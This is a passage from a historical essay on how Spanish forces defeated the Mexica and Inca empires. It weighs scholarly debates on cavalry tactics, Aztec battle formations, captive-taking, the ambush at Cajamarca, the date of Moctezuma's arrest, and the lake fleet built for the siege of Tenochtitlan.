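The Mexica army was also organized. Every able-bodied man owed military service, and young commoners learned to fight in schools run by experienced warriors in each ward, or calpulli. The men of a ward went to war together in companies of 400, and twenty companies nominally made a division of 8,000. Other towns marched under their own banners and leaders. Elite warriors such as the Eagle and Jaguar knights led the charge and supplied officers for the ordinary companies.

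Daniel relies on Ross Hassig for the Aztec battle order. Hassig thought that the warriors stood about six feet apart, perhaps with spearmen in the gaps. A man with a macuahuitl needed that much room to swing it. The line was only deep enough to stop an enemy breaking through, and it was as wide as possible so that its ends could wrap around the other army. This worked well between similar armies. Once the lines met, fighting became a series of individual combats, and a company whose front gave way was likely to run.

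The wide spacing put the warriors at two disadvantages against the Spaniards. If the Spaniards stood three feet apart, for example, each warrior in the front rank would have faced two swordsmen, however many thousands stood behind him. Horsemen could also ride into the gaps. If the warriors crowded forward to bring more men into the fight, they lost the room they needed. Cortés wrote that in one battle the enemy were so numerous that they got in each other's way and could neither fight nor run.

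According to Hassig, the Mexica understood the problem but had good reasons not to switch to dense formations. Retraining professional warriors would have taken a long time, and a packed block of men would have made a better target for Spanish guns. The siege of their capital began only ten months after their first great battle against horsemen on open ground, at Otumba in July 1520, and by then smallpox had killed many of them.

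Robert Martin, in *A Reevaluation of the Role of War Captives in the Aztec Empire* (2023), questions whether these armies fought in open order. He points out that Díaz, who fought them, described Mexica warriors charging with closed ranks and numerous Tlaxcalans in close formation. An anonymous conquistador admired the perfect order of their squadrons, and the friar Diego Durán also wrote of massed formations. Hassig inferred the six-foot spacing from the weapons, and Daniel admits that the Mexica order of battle is largely conjecture. The two accounts may be compatible, since a company could advance in a mass and open out to fight, and a formation that looked dense to a Spaniard may still have been looser than his own. The spacing is the weakest part of Daniel's argument, but his argument about cavalry does not depend on it, because even a dense crowd could not have stopped a charge for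 long without long pikes.

### Cintla and Otumba

At Cintla in March 1519, Cortés's infantry had to fight a much larger Tabascan army on the plain, without allies, while his thirteen horsemen worked their way around through wet ground. The horsemen came up behind the Tabascans, who were busy fighting the foot soldiers, in what Daniel calls a pincer movement. Díaz thought the Tabascans, who had never seen a horse, took horse and rider for one animal, so surprise may have mattered as much as the charge.

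Surprise explains much less at Otumba, because the Mexica had been fighting horsemen for weeks. Guns can't explain much either, because the Spaniards had no cannon left. Díaz counted 400 soldiers, 20 of them mounted and 12 with crossbows, according to the Mexican history site Noticonquista (2020). Brian Geeslin, writing for the Warfare History Network, describes an army that had marched for seven days with enemies in front and behind and almost nothing to eat. When warriors killed two Spanish foragers and a horse, the survivors ate the horse. Cortés had a serious head wound.

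As the Mexica army closed in, Cortés put the men who could still fight in squadrons at the front, back and sides, with horsemen on every side and the wounded in the middle. The old men interviewed for the Florentine Codex remembered that the Spaniards saw the Mexica coming, stopped, and considered how they might succeed against them. Daniel takes this pause as the moment when the Spaniards closed ranks, and Díaz also remembered a halt for orders.

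Spanish and Nahuatl accounts agree that the Mexica then threw themselves on the Spaniards to enclose them. Díaz remembered the infantry fighting "foot to foot" in the middle of the enemy, whose attention was now on the square. Meanwhile the horsemen charged through the warriors and back in parties of five, so there can have been only about four parties. Cortés told the foot soldiers to aim for the leaders. The Nahuatl account describes repeated spearing and many dead from both Tenochtitlan and Tlatelolco, and adds that the warriors who stayed at a distance survived.

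In the Spanish version, the battle ended when the Mexica commander fell. Noticonquista identifies him as Matlatzincatzin, who as *cihuacoatl* ranked second in Tenochtitlan, organised its armies and could govern in the ruler's absence. His army broke, and the Spaniards and their allies chased it. In the passage that Daniel quotes from the Florentine Codex, the Spaniards kept killing until their anger had cooled, then marched away with the porters at the rear. The passage mentions neither a fallen commander nor a rout.

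The archaeologist Brian Fagan thought that killing the leaders decided the battle because it disheartened the common soldiers. Daniel thought the effect was smaller and more practical. Leaders carried the standards that their men followed, so a company that lost its leader could lose its way, but a subordinate could take over. He thought the solid Spanish formation and the repeated charges mattered more. The evidence does not show which explanation is right, because the horsemen also made it possible to reach a commander in the middle of his army.

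The size of that army is also uncertain. In the Mexica version that Sahagún collected, people had stayed behind in Tenochtitlan to gather their dead, although other sources describe a constant pursuit. A separate article on Noticonquista attributes the escape partly to weaker pressure from the Mexica, and also to steady defence and new tactics that made up for the lost weapons. Its author thinks the Spaniards turned the last stage of a humiliating retreat into a heroic story. Otumba is therefore good evidence that twenty horsemen could break up a far larger force on a plain, but not that they routed the full strength of the Mexica empire.

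### Did the Mexica fight to take captives?

The nineteenth-century historian William Prescott believed that Mexica warriors held back from killing, and twentieth-century writers such as George Vaillant and Jacques Soustelle described the capture of victims for sacrifice as the main purpose of Mexica wars. Tzvetan Todorov and Hugh Thomas later cited this restraint as part of the reason Spain won. The claim survives outside specialist work. For example, *What if the Aztecs just had a very different attitude to war?*, in the art magazine Apollo, says the Aztecs thought it dishonourable to kill on the battlefield.

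The anthropologist Barry Isaac answered in *Aztec Warfare* (1983) by going through the chronicles of the empire's wars from 1428 to 1519, which describe a great deal of killing. The chronicler Tezozómoc wrote that when the Mexica attacked the western kingdom of Michoacán in 1478, 32,200 of their men marched out and 400 escaped. Durán gave 24,000, of whom 3,100 returned. Both described men dying on the field rather than being captured. In other campaigns Mexica rulers ordered their troops to take no prisoners, or to kill everyone except small children. Isaac found very few battles in which a ruler clearly wanted the enemy alive. One example comes from Axayacatl's war against the Matlatzinca.

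On Isaac's reading, the rulers wanted tribute and land. They often offered a town lower tribute if it submitted without a fight, although a peaceful surrender gave them no captives. Ordinary soldiers, however, wanted prisoners, because taking them was almost their only way into the nobility. Generals could also use captives to save face. After losing 300 men in a defeat at Metztitlan in 1481, they announced that the army had achieved its aim because it had taken forty prisoners. In a companion article, *The Aztec "Flowery War"*, Isaac argued that even the supposedly ritual wars against Tlaxcala and its neighbours were a failed attempt at conquest.

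Isaac's evidence has weaknesses. His main sources, Durán, Tezozómoc and the anonymous Codex Ramírez, probably all drew on one lost chronicle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Their figures are unreliable, and none of these wars was against Spaniards. Martin offers other evidence. From Durán's descriptions of the yearly rituals, he estimates 250 to 300 sacrifices a year in Tenochtitlan, not tens of thousands, and some of the victims were slaves, women and children. Chemical analysis suggests that about half of the victims found at the main temple had lived in the Valley of Mexico for at least ten years, so they were unlikely to have been recent prisoners of war. An army could capture the rest in the ordinary course of a campaign. Martin adds that a dart from a spear-thrower, a favourite weapon of elite warriors, was much better at killing a man than at disabling him.

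An ambitious warrior might still have tried to capture a Spaniard he could have killed. At Xochimilco, in the lake country south of Tenochtitlan, warriors pulled Cortés off his horse in the spring of 1521, and he lived. If they did hesitate because he was worth more alive, it was the most damaging such mistake of the war. But attempts to take captives could save individual Spaniards without deciding a battle. The Mexica killed many Spaniards on the causeway, and at Otumba the cavalry would have beaten the men surrounding the Spanish square even if they had spared no one.

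### Pits, pikes and streets

Fear of horses wore off quickly. Daniel attributes the value of cavalry to its power to break formations rather than to terror, because people soon learned that horses could die. The Spaniards tried to hide this. V. G. A. Goss (2017), in *Large Llamas with Silver Shoes*, describes how Hernando Pizarro, Francisco's half-brother, had his men bury a horse killed near Tumbes, on the Peruvian coast, so that the local people would not learn they could kill one. The day before the ambush at Cajamarca, Hernando de Soto rode so close to Atahualpa that the horse's breath stirred the fringe on Atahualpa's forehead. Atahualpa did not raise his head, and he had some of his own soldiers executed for stepping back from another horse.

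The Mexica and their subjects dug pits for the horses, but Hassig judged most of their new methods static, since they worked only if the Spaniards moved into the right place. Pikes tipped with captured sword blades were more promising. At Xochimilco, a mass of men with improvised pikes, possibly with the lake behind them, stopped a cavalry charge at a bridge. Cortés fell from his horse during the charge, and Spanish foot soldiers and Indigenous allies had to rescue him.

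At Xochimilco, infantry withstood a cavalry charge, but they needed long weapons, packed ranks and ground too narrow for the riders to go round them. The Mexica never managed this on an open plain. They did best in the streets and on the causeways, where horses had no room to turn and the Spanish infantry could not form up properly. During the siege of 1521 the Spaniards and their allies spent much of their effort pulling down houses and filling gaps in the causeways, partly to give the horses room.

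### Manco Inca's war, 1536–1537

When Manco Inca rose against the Spaniards in Peru, both sides had had more than three years to learn from each other. His armies closed in on Cuzco in the spring of 1536 and occupied the surrounding hills. Perhaps eighty of the Spaniards inside had horses, and a larger number of Andean allies fought beside them. The attackers burned much of the city by slinging heated stones onto its thatched roofs. They also barricaded the streets and flooded fields outside the city to bog down the horses.

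Alonso Enríquez de Guzmán, a Spanish horseman who lived through the siege, described the Andeans' other tactics. They threw *ayllas*, three round stones sewn into leather and tied to cords, which wrapped around a horse's legs or pinned a man's arms to his sides. They slung stones heavy enough to kill a horse, and he rated the effect only a little below that of a harquebus. They also dug pits set with stakes and covered them with straw and earth, and a rider whose horse fell in usually died. Goss points out that all the tactics Guzmán listed were aimed at horses. Guzmán thought the Andeans were still much afraid of cavalry, but that their mountains gave them an excellent defence against it.

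The attackers had also taken Sacsayhuamán, a fortress of huge stone walls on the hill above Cuzco, from which they could strike the city. To win it back, Juan Pizarro, another of Francisco's half-brothers, led about fifty horsemen out through the siege lines as if heading for the coast, then circled to the level ground behind the fortress. The horses could not get over the walls, so he attacked on foot, and a defender's stone struck him on the head and killed him. Hernando Pizarro finished the assault with scaling ladders over the following days.

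Goss retells Pedro Pizarro's description of one of the last defenders, a warrior with a Spanish helmet and shield, a sword in one hand and a club in the other. Hernando admired him and ordered his men to take him alive, but the warrior threw himself from the battlements. By this stage an Inca noble could fight a Spaniard with Spanish equipment, and Manco had learned to ride. Manco's son Titu Cusi called him a skilled horseman, though Manco seems to have been the only one in his army.

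Francisco Pizarro sent one column after another from Lima to relieve Cuzco. The roads into the highlands ran along the bottoms of deep gorges. Manco's general Kisu Yupanki waited until a column was well inside a gorge, then had his men block the way and roll boulders down the slopes. He destroyed a column under Gonzalo de Tapia that had about seventy horsemen, nearly as many as the Spaniards had in Cuzco. Riders in a ravine could not charge uphill, turn round quickly or spread out, and they had no block of infantry to shelter behind. Well over a hundred Spaniards died in the four lost columns, more than had died in the whole invasion up to then.

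Kisu then took his army down to attack Lima, which lay on a flat coastal plain. As he led his men towards the city, Spanish horsemen charged and killed him and many of his captains, and his army withdrew. He had won every time in the gorges with much the same soldiers, and this was the first time he had met cavalry on level ground. The comparison is about as close to a controlled experiment as either war offers, although the defenders of Lima also had many Andean allies.

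Spanish horsemen also controlled the valley floor around Cuzco. Titu Cusi remembered a white horse that did the attackers great damage, though this detail may come partly from the Spanish legend that Saint James rode to the city's rescue. But controlling the valley did not bring the Spaniards victory. Hernando Pizarro took about seventy horsemen to attack Manco at Ollantaytambo, a terraced stronghold down the valley. The defenders held the terraces and diverted a river onto the plain below, and he had to retreat through the water. The siege of Cuzco ended because Manco's farmer-soldiers had to go home to plant and because Diego de Almagro, Francisco Pizarro's partner, came back from Chile in 1537 with several hundred men.

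### How much the horse was worth

Samuel Edgerton objected in Times Higher Education to Restall's ranking of the sword above the horse, and compared the mounted lancer to the T-34, the Soviet tank of the Second World War. He wrote that the Spaniards had only a few horses, but their enemies had none and no effective defence against them. Edgerton also rejected Restall's picture of the conquistadors as civilians without military training. Many came from Extremadura, in western Spain, where in his view every young man grew up riding with a sword and lance.

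Espino López considers the comparison of horses to tanks, which John Hemming had also used, clearly excessive. The horses were too few to count as cavalry in the European sense, and the stepped Inca roads were dangerous for them. When Pizarro turned inland towards Atahualpa, some of his men grumbled that they should have waited on the plains, because horses were worth little in the mountains.

Two early battles on the Gulf coast bear on Restall's ranking. Hernández de Córdoba lost at Champotón in 1517 without horses, and Cortés won nearby at Cintla two years later with them. Neither expedition had local allies. Cortés also had roughly five times as many men and some cannon, so horses do not explain the whole difference, but it seems unlikely that the sword alone would have given him so complete a victory.

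Edgerton is wrong that there was no effective defence against Spanish horsemen. Kisu Yupanki had one, and the men at the Xochimilco bridge had one for an afternoon. Both defences depended on the terrain, which suggests the narrower claim that on a plain, no Indigenous army in either war found a reliable way to stop even a dozen or two horsemen.

Having more horses did not guarantee a conquest either. Hernando de Soto took about 350 to Florida in 1539, far more than Cortés or Pizarro began with, and his expedition failed. The Spaniards also took proportionately more horses to Chile than to Peru. There the Reche, ancestors of today's Mapuche, learned to fight on horseback, and the war went on for generations.

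## Surprise attacks and the capture of rulers

Cortés and Pizarro each asked to meet the ruler, which got Cortés along a causeway into Tenochtitlan and Pizarro into the middle of an Inca army. A cavalry charge could clear a plain, but it could not have got them to either place. Each man then took the ruler prisoner and tried to govern or bargain through him. While this worked, it gave a few hundred men influence that they could not have won with weapons alone.

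### How the method worked

The Spaniards presented themselves as ambassadors. They sent gifts and friendly messages, sometimes with an offer of military help, and asked to see the ruler in person. According to López de Gómara, whom Townsend quotes in *Burying the White Gods*, Moctezuma thought it dishonourable to make war on a handful of strangers who called themselves ambassadors. Once the Spaniards were close, they needed only enough men to overpower the attendants in a room or a square. They kept their prisoner alive, left him his servants and his court, and had their demands issued as his commands.

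In both empires, governors, generals and tribute collectors took their orders from one man. While a captive ruler kept giving orders, an officer who attacked his captors would be disobeying him and might get him killed. If he died, the nobles could replace him, so he was usually more useful to the Spanish alive. The art historian Adam Herring argues in *Art and Vision in the Inca Empire* that Pizarro meant to capture or kill Atahualpa to leave the Inca armies paralysed, perhaps for weeks.

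In his second letter, Cortés gave the king similar reasons for holding Moctezuma. *Cortes Decides to Imprison Moctezuma* (Fitch, 2004) reproduces the passage. He wrote that the lands subject to Moctezuma would submit more easily if the Spanish held him. He also admitted that his men were "somewhat troublesome and difficult to please", and feared that Moctezuma, if annoyed, might wipe them out. Later in the letter, in Fitch's *Cortes Forces Moctezuma to Tell Mexicas to Obey King of Spain* (2004), Cortés claimed to have consulted Moctezuma and then given a whole province a new lord, who obeyed him.

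Capturing a ruler could help the Spanish take an empire only if many people obeyed him. Hernando de Soto, who had been at Cajamarca, took chiefs hostage on his march through Florida and beyond. None of them ruled more than a small region, so he gained porters and food from them but not control of an empire.

### Cajamarca, 15–16 November 1532

Pizarro's men came into the Cajamarca valley late on a Friday, cold and wet from the mountain passes, and found the town almost empty. They seized a minor Inca official, who told them that Atahualpa was camped with his army on the other side of the valley. White tents covered the fields for a league around the camp. The Spaniards guessed that he had 40,000 or 80,000 soldiers, and twenty years later Inca nobles remembered about 87,000, with 30,000 male attendants. Herring puts the whole camp, including women and servants, at well over 100,000 people.

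Pizarro quickly sent about twenty horsemen to the camp, where they waited for some hours before Atahualpa received them. According to Covey, they brought presents and offered to fight his enemies for him. Atahualpa gave them maize beer, an Inca sign that he regarded the strangers as his subjects, and agreed to meet Pizarro the next day. Back in the town, the other Spaniards were already preparing an ambush. They put their guns on a ceremonial platform in the main square and hid horsemen in the buildings around it. They expected the Incas to attack first, and one witness recalled men wetting themselves from terror that night. They waited in position all the next day while the gunners passed on news of Atahualpa's approach.

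Atahualpa came slowly, in a litter, along a narrow causeway. Servants in chequered clothes swept the road ahead of him, and his bodyguard sang. He brought five or six thousand people, a few of them with slings, but his bodyguard was unarmed and his veteran soldiers were not with him. Many were still in camp, waiting their turn to join the procession. When he reached the square in the late afternoon, he saw no Spaniards. He thought they might have fled, but the people he sent into the buildings found them hiding. He ordered the Spaniards out and demanded compensation for the goods they had stolen and the people they had killed on their way through his lands.

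Vicente de Valverde, a Dominican friar, came out with an interpreter, a cross and a religious book. His speech was probably a version of the *requerimiento*, a legal text of 1513 that Spanish commanders had to read to Indigenous peoples before attacking them. It claimed that the Church's authority gave the Spanish crown the right to rule them. Other commanders had read it to trees and empty huts, or muttered it at the edge of sleeping villages.

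Seed (1991), in *Failing to Marvel*, compares conflicting accounts of what happened to the book. Pizarro's secretary, Jerez, wrote that Atahualpa could not open it and struck Valverde's arm when the friar reached over to help. Atahualpa then opened it himself, showed no wonder at the writing, and threw it five or six paces away. Titu Cusi said that his uncle Atahualpa threw it down because a Spaniard had earlier poured the beer he offered onto the ground. Garcilaso de la Vega, the son of a Spaniard and an Inca noblewoman, suggested that Valverde had dropped it. Seed does not settle what happened, but argues that Jerez was annoyed because Spaniards expected Indigenous people to marvel at writing as proof of Spanish superiority, and Atahualpa had not. The incident may have prompted Pizarro to begin the ambush but cannot explain it, because the guns and horsemen were in place a day before Atahualpa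 saw the book.

Valverde went back to Pizarro, who called out the signal. The guns fired, and the horsemen rode out of the buildings into the crowd. Pizarro headed for Atahualpa's litter on foot, and by Jerez's account only four men could keep up with him. They hacked at the bearers until the litter toppled, and Pizarro seized Atahualpa and pulled him to safety. The other Spaniards went on killing people who could not get out of the square, and horsemen chased down those who fled into the fields. Modern estimates of the dead range from five to seven thousand.

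Atahualpa held court as a prisoner in the palace at Cajamarca for the next eight months, while his subjects brought in the gold and silver for his ransom. Pizarro took the treasure and had him garrotted anyway, on 26 July 1533. The captivity also gave Pizarro time to enlarge his army in the middle of a hostile country, from 168 Spaniards in November to between 300 and 500 when they left for Cuzco on 11 August.

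### Two readings of the ambush

Jared Diamond uses Cajamarca to ask why Atahualpa did not cross the ocean and capture the king of Spain. His answer, according to PBS's *Conquest* on the website of his television series, is that Eurasian geography had given the Spaniards horses, steel and writing. The Incas had no iron, and their llamas could not carry a rider. They had also heard nothing of events in Mexico, but Pizarro's men knew how Cortés had captured an emperor there twelve years earlier. According to the site, the Inca empire lay in ruins "in a matter of hours" after the ambush.

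Covey objects to this kind of claim. He argues that Cajamarca was a violent betrayal of ongoing negotiations, not a battle, and that its reputation as a world-changing victory came later. Seventeenth-century Spanish writers, competing with Protestant colonisers, treated Pizarro's survival as a miracle, and nineteenth-century Europeans saw it as proof of Western superiority. The cover of Diamond's book reproduces a Victorian painting of the scene.

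Covey is right that the empire did not fall in hours, since Manco Inca could still besiege Cuzco and Lima in 1536. The death toll is also a poor measure of Spanish weapons, because most of the victims were unarmed attendants in an enclosed square. But Diamond is still right to ask the larger question of why Spaniards with horses, guns and a report from Mexico were in Peru at all, and why Atahualpa had never heard of them. Townsend, who dislikes triumphal histories, welcomed Diamond's book because it explained the gap in technology without assuming a difference in intelligence. Diamond goes wrong when he treats the capture of a ruler as the conquest of his state.

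The two sides also disagree about whether Atahualpa was a ruler in the full sense. Covey stresses that the Spaniards knew he had no legitimate claim to the throne. Herring replies that the people who called him a usurper were his Inca rivals and Pizarro's supporters, who wanted to clear Pizarro of killing a king. The eyewitness accounts that Covey cites appeared in 1534, after the execution, so they deserve some of the same suspicion. Atahualpa's legal title probably mattered little to the ambush, because the army outside the town was his own and its generals regarded him as their king.

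### When did Cortés seize Moctezuma?

Cortés told the king that he seized Moctezuma six days after entering Tenochtitlan. His pretext was the killing of some Spaniards near the coast, for which he blamed a Mexica noble called Qualpopoca. He asked Moctezuma to move into the Spaniards' quarters while he investigated, and promised to let him keep his liberty and his servants. After a long conversation Moctezuma agreed, and weeping nobles carried him there in a litter.

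Bernal Díaz gave a rougher account of Moctezuma's seizure. In the American Historical Association's *Spaniards Put Moctezuma under House Arrest*, he recalls that he and the others decided on it the evening before, prayed all night and went to the palace armed, with the horses saddled. He says Doña Marina, Cortés's Indigenous interpreter, advised Moctezuma to go quietly if he wanted to live. About two weeks later, Cortés publicly burned Qualpopoca and fifteen other men and kept Moctezuma in irons for part of the day.

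The historian Francis Brooks argued in 1995 that Cortés could not have arrested Moctezuma in November 1519. Brooks reasoned that if Cortés had taken control of Mexico then, he would have written to the king at once. Cortés had men who could build ships, yet he sent no word of it to anyone for months. His letter also describes Moctezuma as a prisoner in one passage and as a ruler in full command in another. Brooks dated the arrest to April 1520, when Narváez's fleet reached the coast.

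Townsend also doubts that Cortés seized Moctezuma early on. The Spaniards numbered about five hundred, depended on the Mexica for all their food, and could not have arrested the ruler without causing chaos. Andrés de Tapia recalled that Cortés let nobody go further than a musket-shot from their quarters without permission, which suggests that the Spaniards did not control the city. Francisco de Aguilar praised Moctezuma's clean dishes, then explained that they were not gold or silver because he was a captive. To Townsend, this sounds as if Aguilar had suddenly remembered that he was supposed to be describing a prisoner. By April, however, a larger Spanish army had come to arrest Cortés, and he had little left to lose. He needed Moctezuma in his power to persuade its soldiers that he, Cortés, ruled the country.

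The evidence for an April arrest is suggestive but not conclusive. Witnesses in later lawsuits swore that soldiers had guarded Moctezuma day and night in this period, and the Annals of Tlatelolco place his detention just before the festival massacre. The friar Diego Durán wrote that Moctezuma was captive for eighty days, which would date his capture to 10 April, counting back from his death on 29 June. But Durán had also seen an Indigenous painting that he interpreted as showing Moctezuma in irons on the day he welcomed the Spaniards. No conquistador, not even among Cortés's enemies, publicly denied the early arrest, and Townsend attributes their silence to a shared legal interest. Charles V could annex only lands that submitted willingly or that he won in a just war. If Moctezuma had submitted before his people rose, they were rebels, and every Spaniard's claim to land and tribute was safer.

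*Rendición, convivencia y muerte en Tenochtitlán* (Molina Villeta 2024), a review of the sources, accepts Brooks's point about the missing letter but concludes that Moctezuma and Cortés made a pact. On this view, Moctezuma could have killed the Spaniards but knew that others would follow, so he chose to deal with Cortés. Even Cortés's account reads more like a negotiated move than an arrest. Molina Villeta also relies on petitions from Moctezuma's descendants, written in 1547 and 1586, which describe his loyalty to the Spanish crown and mention no arrest. The petitions are weaker evidence, because the petitioners wanted money and property in return for his services, and a willing ally had a better claim than a prisoner. Juan Cano, who made the 1547 petition for his wife, Moctezuma's daughter Isabel, is an especially unreliable witness. Townsend notes that he once denied in a lawsuit that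 the Mexica lords had ever sworn loyalty to Spain, then reversed himself in his next document.

The Spaniards spent 235 days in or around Tenochtitlan between their arrival and the Noche Triste, a period that has perplexed many historians, according to a review in Letras Libres (2019). Matthew Restall, whom the review discusses, suggests that Moctezuma wanted the Spaniards for his collection of animals and extraordinary people.

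If Cortés seized Moctezuma in November, five hundred men ruled an empire through a captive for more than five months. If he did it in April, they were guests for most of that time and held him for only five or six weeks before the city rose against them. The April date fits their dependence on Mexica food much better. If it is right, the occupation of Tenochtitlan is poor evidence that a small force can run a large state by holding its ruler.

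### The festival massacre

In May 1520, while Cortés was on the coast dealing with Narváez, Pedro de Alvarado's men attacked warriors who were dancing at a religious festival. Cano later told the chronicler Oviedo that the Spaniards cut people down without sparing anyone, and that the injustice was obvious to all.

Alvarado's massacre resembled Cajamarca in being a sudden attack on a ceremonial crowd. Atahualpa's followers went on obeying him after Pizarro captured him, but Alvarado's attack destroyed the obedience that made the captive Moctezuma useful to the Spaniards. According to the Florentine Codex, as Molina Villeta summarises it, the nobles abandoned Moctezuma and hid, and he went on giving orders that nobody followed. He told the crowd that they were no match for the Spaniards, but they kept fighting and stopped supplying food. An inhabitant of the city remembered the Spaniards'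 horses eating the straw mats off the floor.

Spanish writers said that Moctezuma's own people killed him with a thrown stone, while several Indigenous and mestizo authors said that the Spaniards murdered him. Molina Villeta asks why Cortés would have killed his only ally in a city in revolt. The question has no good answer, although by then Moctezuma could no longer protect Cortés.

Once the Mexica and the Incas were openly at war with the Spaniards, their rulers were much harder to seize. The later Mexica rulers stayed out of reach, and the Spaniards captured Cuauhtémoc only as the city fell. Manco Inca and his sons kept to the mountains of Vilcabamba, where the Spaniards did not capture a ruler until 1572. The Incas and the Mexica also used surprise. Manco's generals ambushed and destroyed Spanish columns in the gorges, and Mexica canoemen once lured two Spanish boats into shallow water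 and took them. Narváez's soldiers lost to a night attack by Cortés's men although they had as much steel and more horses, which suggests that surprise was an advantage in its own right.

### Were the Spaniards taken for gods?

Moctezuma and Atahualpa would have been easier to trick if they had believed the Spaniards were gods. In the popular account, the Mexica took Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl, whom they expected to return from the east in 1519. Townsend finds no meaningful evidence that anyone told of such a return before the conquest. Quetzalcoatl was not especially important in Tenochtitlan. He did matter in Cholula, but in her account that city mounted a concerted attack on Cortés as he marched inland. Book 12 of the Florentine Codex, the main source for the legend, says that the Mexica had already taken another captain for Quetzalcoatl in 1518, which undermines the supposed significance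 of Cortés's arrival in 1519. The historian Susan Gillespie traced the god through every sixteenth-century text that names him and found the complete story only in Sahagún's edition of the 1560s. Although Cortés readily flattered himself, he never wrote that anyone took him for a god.

Nahuatl speakers called the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". But the word could also refer to a capricious, powerful being or to a human who impersonated a god in a ceremony, and some of these impersonators were sacrificed. People normally named a stranger by his town or social role, and the Spaniards had no known town or recognised role. The Florentine Codex still uses the word in describing Cuauhtémoc's surrender, after the Mexica had spent more than a year killing and cursing Spaniards. In Durán's history, Moctezuma sends sorcerers against the newcomers, which would make little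 sense if he thought they were gods.

Other scholars give religion more weight. Miguel León-Portilla believed that the Mexica at first saw the Spaniards' arrival as the return of Quetzalcoatl. The historian of religion Davíd Carrasco, reviewing Townsend's later history of the Aztecs in Literary Review, emphasises a cosmology in which gods were present in everyday life. This is a fair point about Mexica culture, but it does not show what Moctezuma thought of Cortés. Townsend's later book, according to Mexico News Daily's *Fifth Sun, a history of the Aztecs*, draws on annals that Nahuas wrote for their descendants, and it too denies that belief in white gods led to the loss of the Mexica empire.

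Moctezuma's actions also look more like calculation than awe. He had the coast watched from 1517, sent painters to record the Spaniards' men, horses and ships, and apparently tried at least twice to have the Spaniards killed on the road. In Townsend's view, he let them in because a costly battle near the capital would have encouraged his subjects to revolt. Atahualpa seems to have underestimated the Spaniards, whereas in the legend he was in awe of them. He served them beer as if they were his subjects, demanded payment for the damage they had done, and left his best troops in camp.

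### Experience, skill and luck

By 1519 the Spaniards had a generation of practice at seizing leaders. Herring describes the invitation at Cajamarca as a ruse that European slavers and bush fighters had used in the Americas for decades. James Lockhart and Stuart Schwartz found that the invaders developed a standard method early on, though the Mexica made them hesitate more than anyone else did. Cortés used it on a small scale before he left the coast in 1519, when he took several chiefs hostage to protect the men he left at Vera Cruz. Covey traces the method further back, to the knightly custom of capturing nobles for ransom. Pizarro's men knew this custom from ballads about El Cid and from recent news, since Charles V's soldiers had held Pope Clement VII for ransom in 1527.

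Printing may have helped to spread the idea of capturing a ruler, as Diamond claims, although Pizarro could not read and had lived among men who practised the method. In his second letter, which was printed, Cortés wrote that he and a few hundred men seized Moctezuma within a week of meeting him and then governed quietly through him. Pizarro seized Atahualpa within a day of meeting him. If Brooks and Townsend are right, Cortés's account was partly false.

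Experience was still an advantage for the Spanish, because each expedition could learn from the previous ones, while Atahualpa knew nothing of what had happened to Moctezuma. Durán wrote that Moctezuma called in sages from across his kingdom to tell him who the strangers were, but they found nothing in their books. Moctezuma gathered information as diligently as Cortés did, but he had no earlier case to compare it with.

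A successful surprise attack took more than skill. Alvarado had the same Caribbean background as Cortés and had sailed on the 1518 voyage along the Mexican coast, yet his surprise attack nearly destroyed the expedition. Pizarro's plan depended on Atahualpa choosing to enter the town, arrive late in the day and leave his veterans behind. If Atahualpa had first sent soldiers to occupy the square, the 168 exhausted Spaniards would have been trapped in the buildings where they were hiding.

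## Ships, reinforcements and the siege of Tenochtitlan

By the end of June 1520 the Spaniards had to leave Tenochtitlan, and the only way off the island was along a causeway. They chose the one that ran west to the town of Tacuba. *Vinci Non Possum* (1940), a U.S. Naval Institute study of the campaign, reports that the causeways were wide enough for eight horsemen abreast. Gaps in the causeways let canoes pass through, and the Mexica had removed the wooden bridges that normally crossed them. The Spaniards brought a portable bridge, but it jammed at the first gap.

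Men in canoes gathered on both sides of the causeway and shot arrows into the column's flanks from beyond the reach of swords and lances. Horses were no more use here than in the streets. The infantry could not keep close order across a water-filled gap, and men pressing forward from behind pushed others into the lake. The army lost all its cannon and powder and, by HistoryNet's account, most of its crossbows and harquebuses, so the Naval Institute study's praise of the retreat as orderly is hard to believe.

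Estimates of the Spanish dead range from the 150 Cortés admitted to the more than 860 Bernal Díaz counted over five days of fighting, including Otumba. The Naval Institute's study says about half the Spaniards died, but it assumes an army of only 600. HistoryNet says no more than a fifth of Cortés's force survived, which is too low if it means only Spaniards, since later musters imply about 500 survivors. A loss of 600 or more, over half the army, fits the musters best.

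### Building a fleet in the mountains

Cortés recognized the danger of the lake early, and soon after he reached Tenochtitlan his carpenters began building four sailing vessels. The Spaniards used them to explore and map the lake in the spring of 1520, but the Mexica burned them. Mira Caballos (2021), in *El arma naval en la conquista de Tenochtitlan*, dates the burning after the Noche Triste. The Naval Institute's study, which counts only two vessels, dates their loss before it. The earlier date is more likely, because Cortés would probably have used armed ships when canoes attacked his retreating column.

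In September 1520 Cortés asked Martín López, a shipwright from Seville, to build six more ships. López answered that a lake of that size, defended by so many canoes, would need at least twelve. He built thirteen, one of them a small boat for carrying messages.

The carpenters cut and shaped the timber safely in Tlaxcala, across the mountains from the lake. Cortés sent to Vera Cruz for iron, nails, sails and tackle, much of it from the ships he had run aground in 1519. He had no pitch, so he had some of his men make it in a nearby forest. López dammed a river, floated the finished hulls to check that they were stable, and took them apart. Early in 1521 about 8,000 Tlaxcalan porters carried the pieces to Texcoco, on the eastern shore, guarded by a similar number of warriors. Cortés watched the column arrive and said it took six hours to pass.

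Texcoco stood some way back from the water, so several thousand local labourers spent almost two months digging a canal about two and a half kilometres long. The canal carried so little water that they had to dam it in stages. Mexica raiders tried at least three times to destroy the vessels before the Spaniards launched them on 28 April 1521, seven months after López began work.

Historians call these vessels brigantines, but Mira Caballos thinks they were closer to *fustas*, which were light, fast galleys. He takes their measurements from C. Harvey Gardiner's *Naval Power in the Conquest of Mexico* (1956). Gardiner called his own reconstruction conjectural. Most were 11 to 12 metres long and about two metres wide, and they drew 56 to 70 centimetres of water. They had high sides to keep boarders out, a small raised platform at each end, six oars on each side, and sails. Each carried a small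 gun in the bow, and the flagship carried two, so the fleet used fourteen of the army's eighteen cannon.

Few Spaniards wanted to row, because they thought it beneath them and feared missing the plunder. Cortés picked mostly sailors and promised them equal shares. Mira Caballos gives each vessel a captain, twelve rowers, six crossbowmen and six harquebusiers, or 325 men in all, about a third of the Spanish army. The total is plausible, since Cortés wrote of more than 250 men aboard during the siege, but the number of marksmen is implausibly high. Thirteen crews with twelve marksmen each would have needed 156, and Cortés had mustered only 118 crossbowmen and harquebusiers in April, some of whom fought on land.

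### The first battle on the lake

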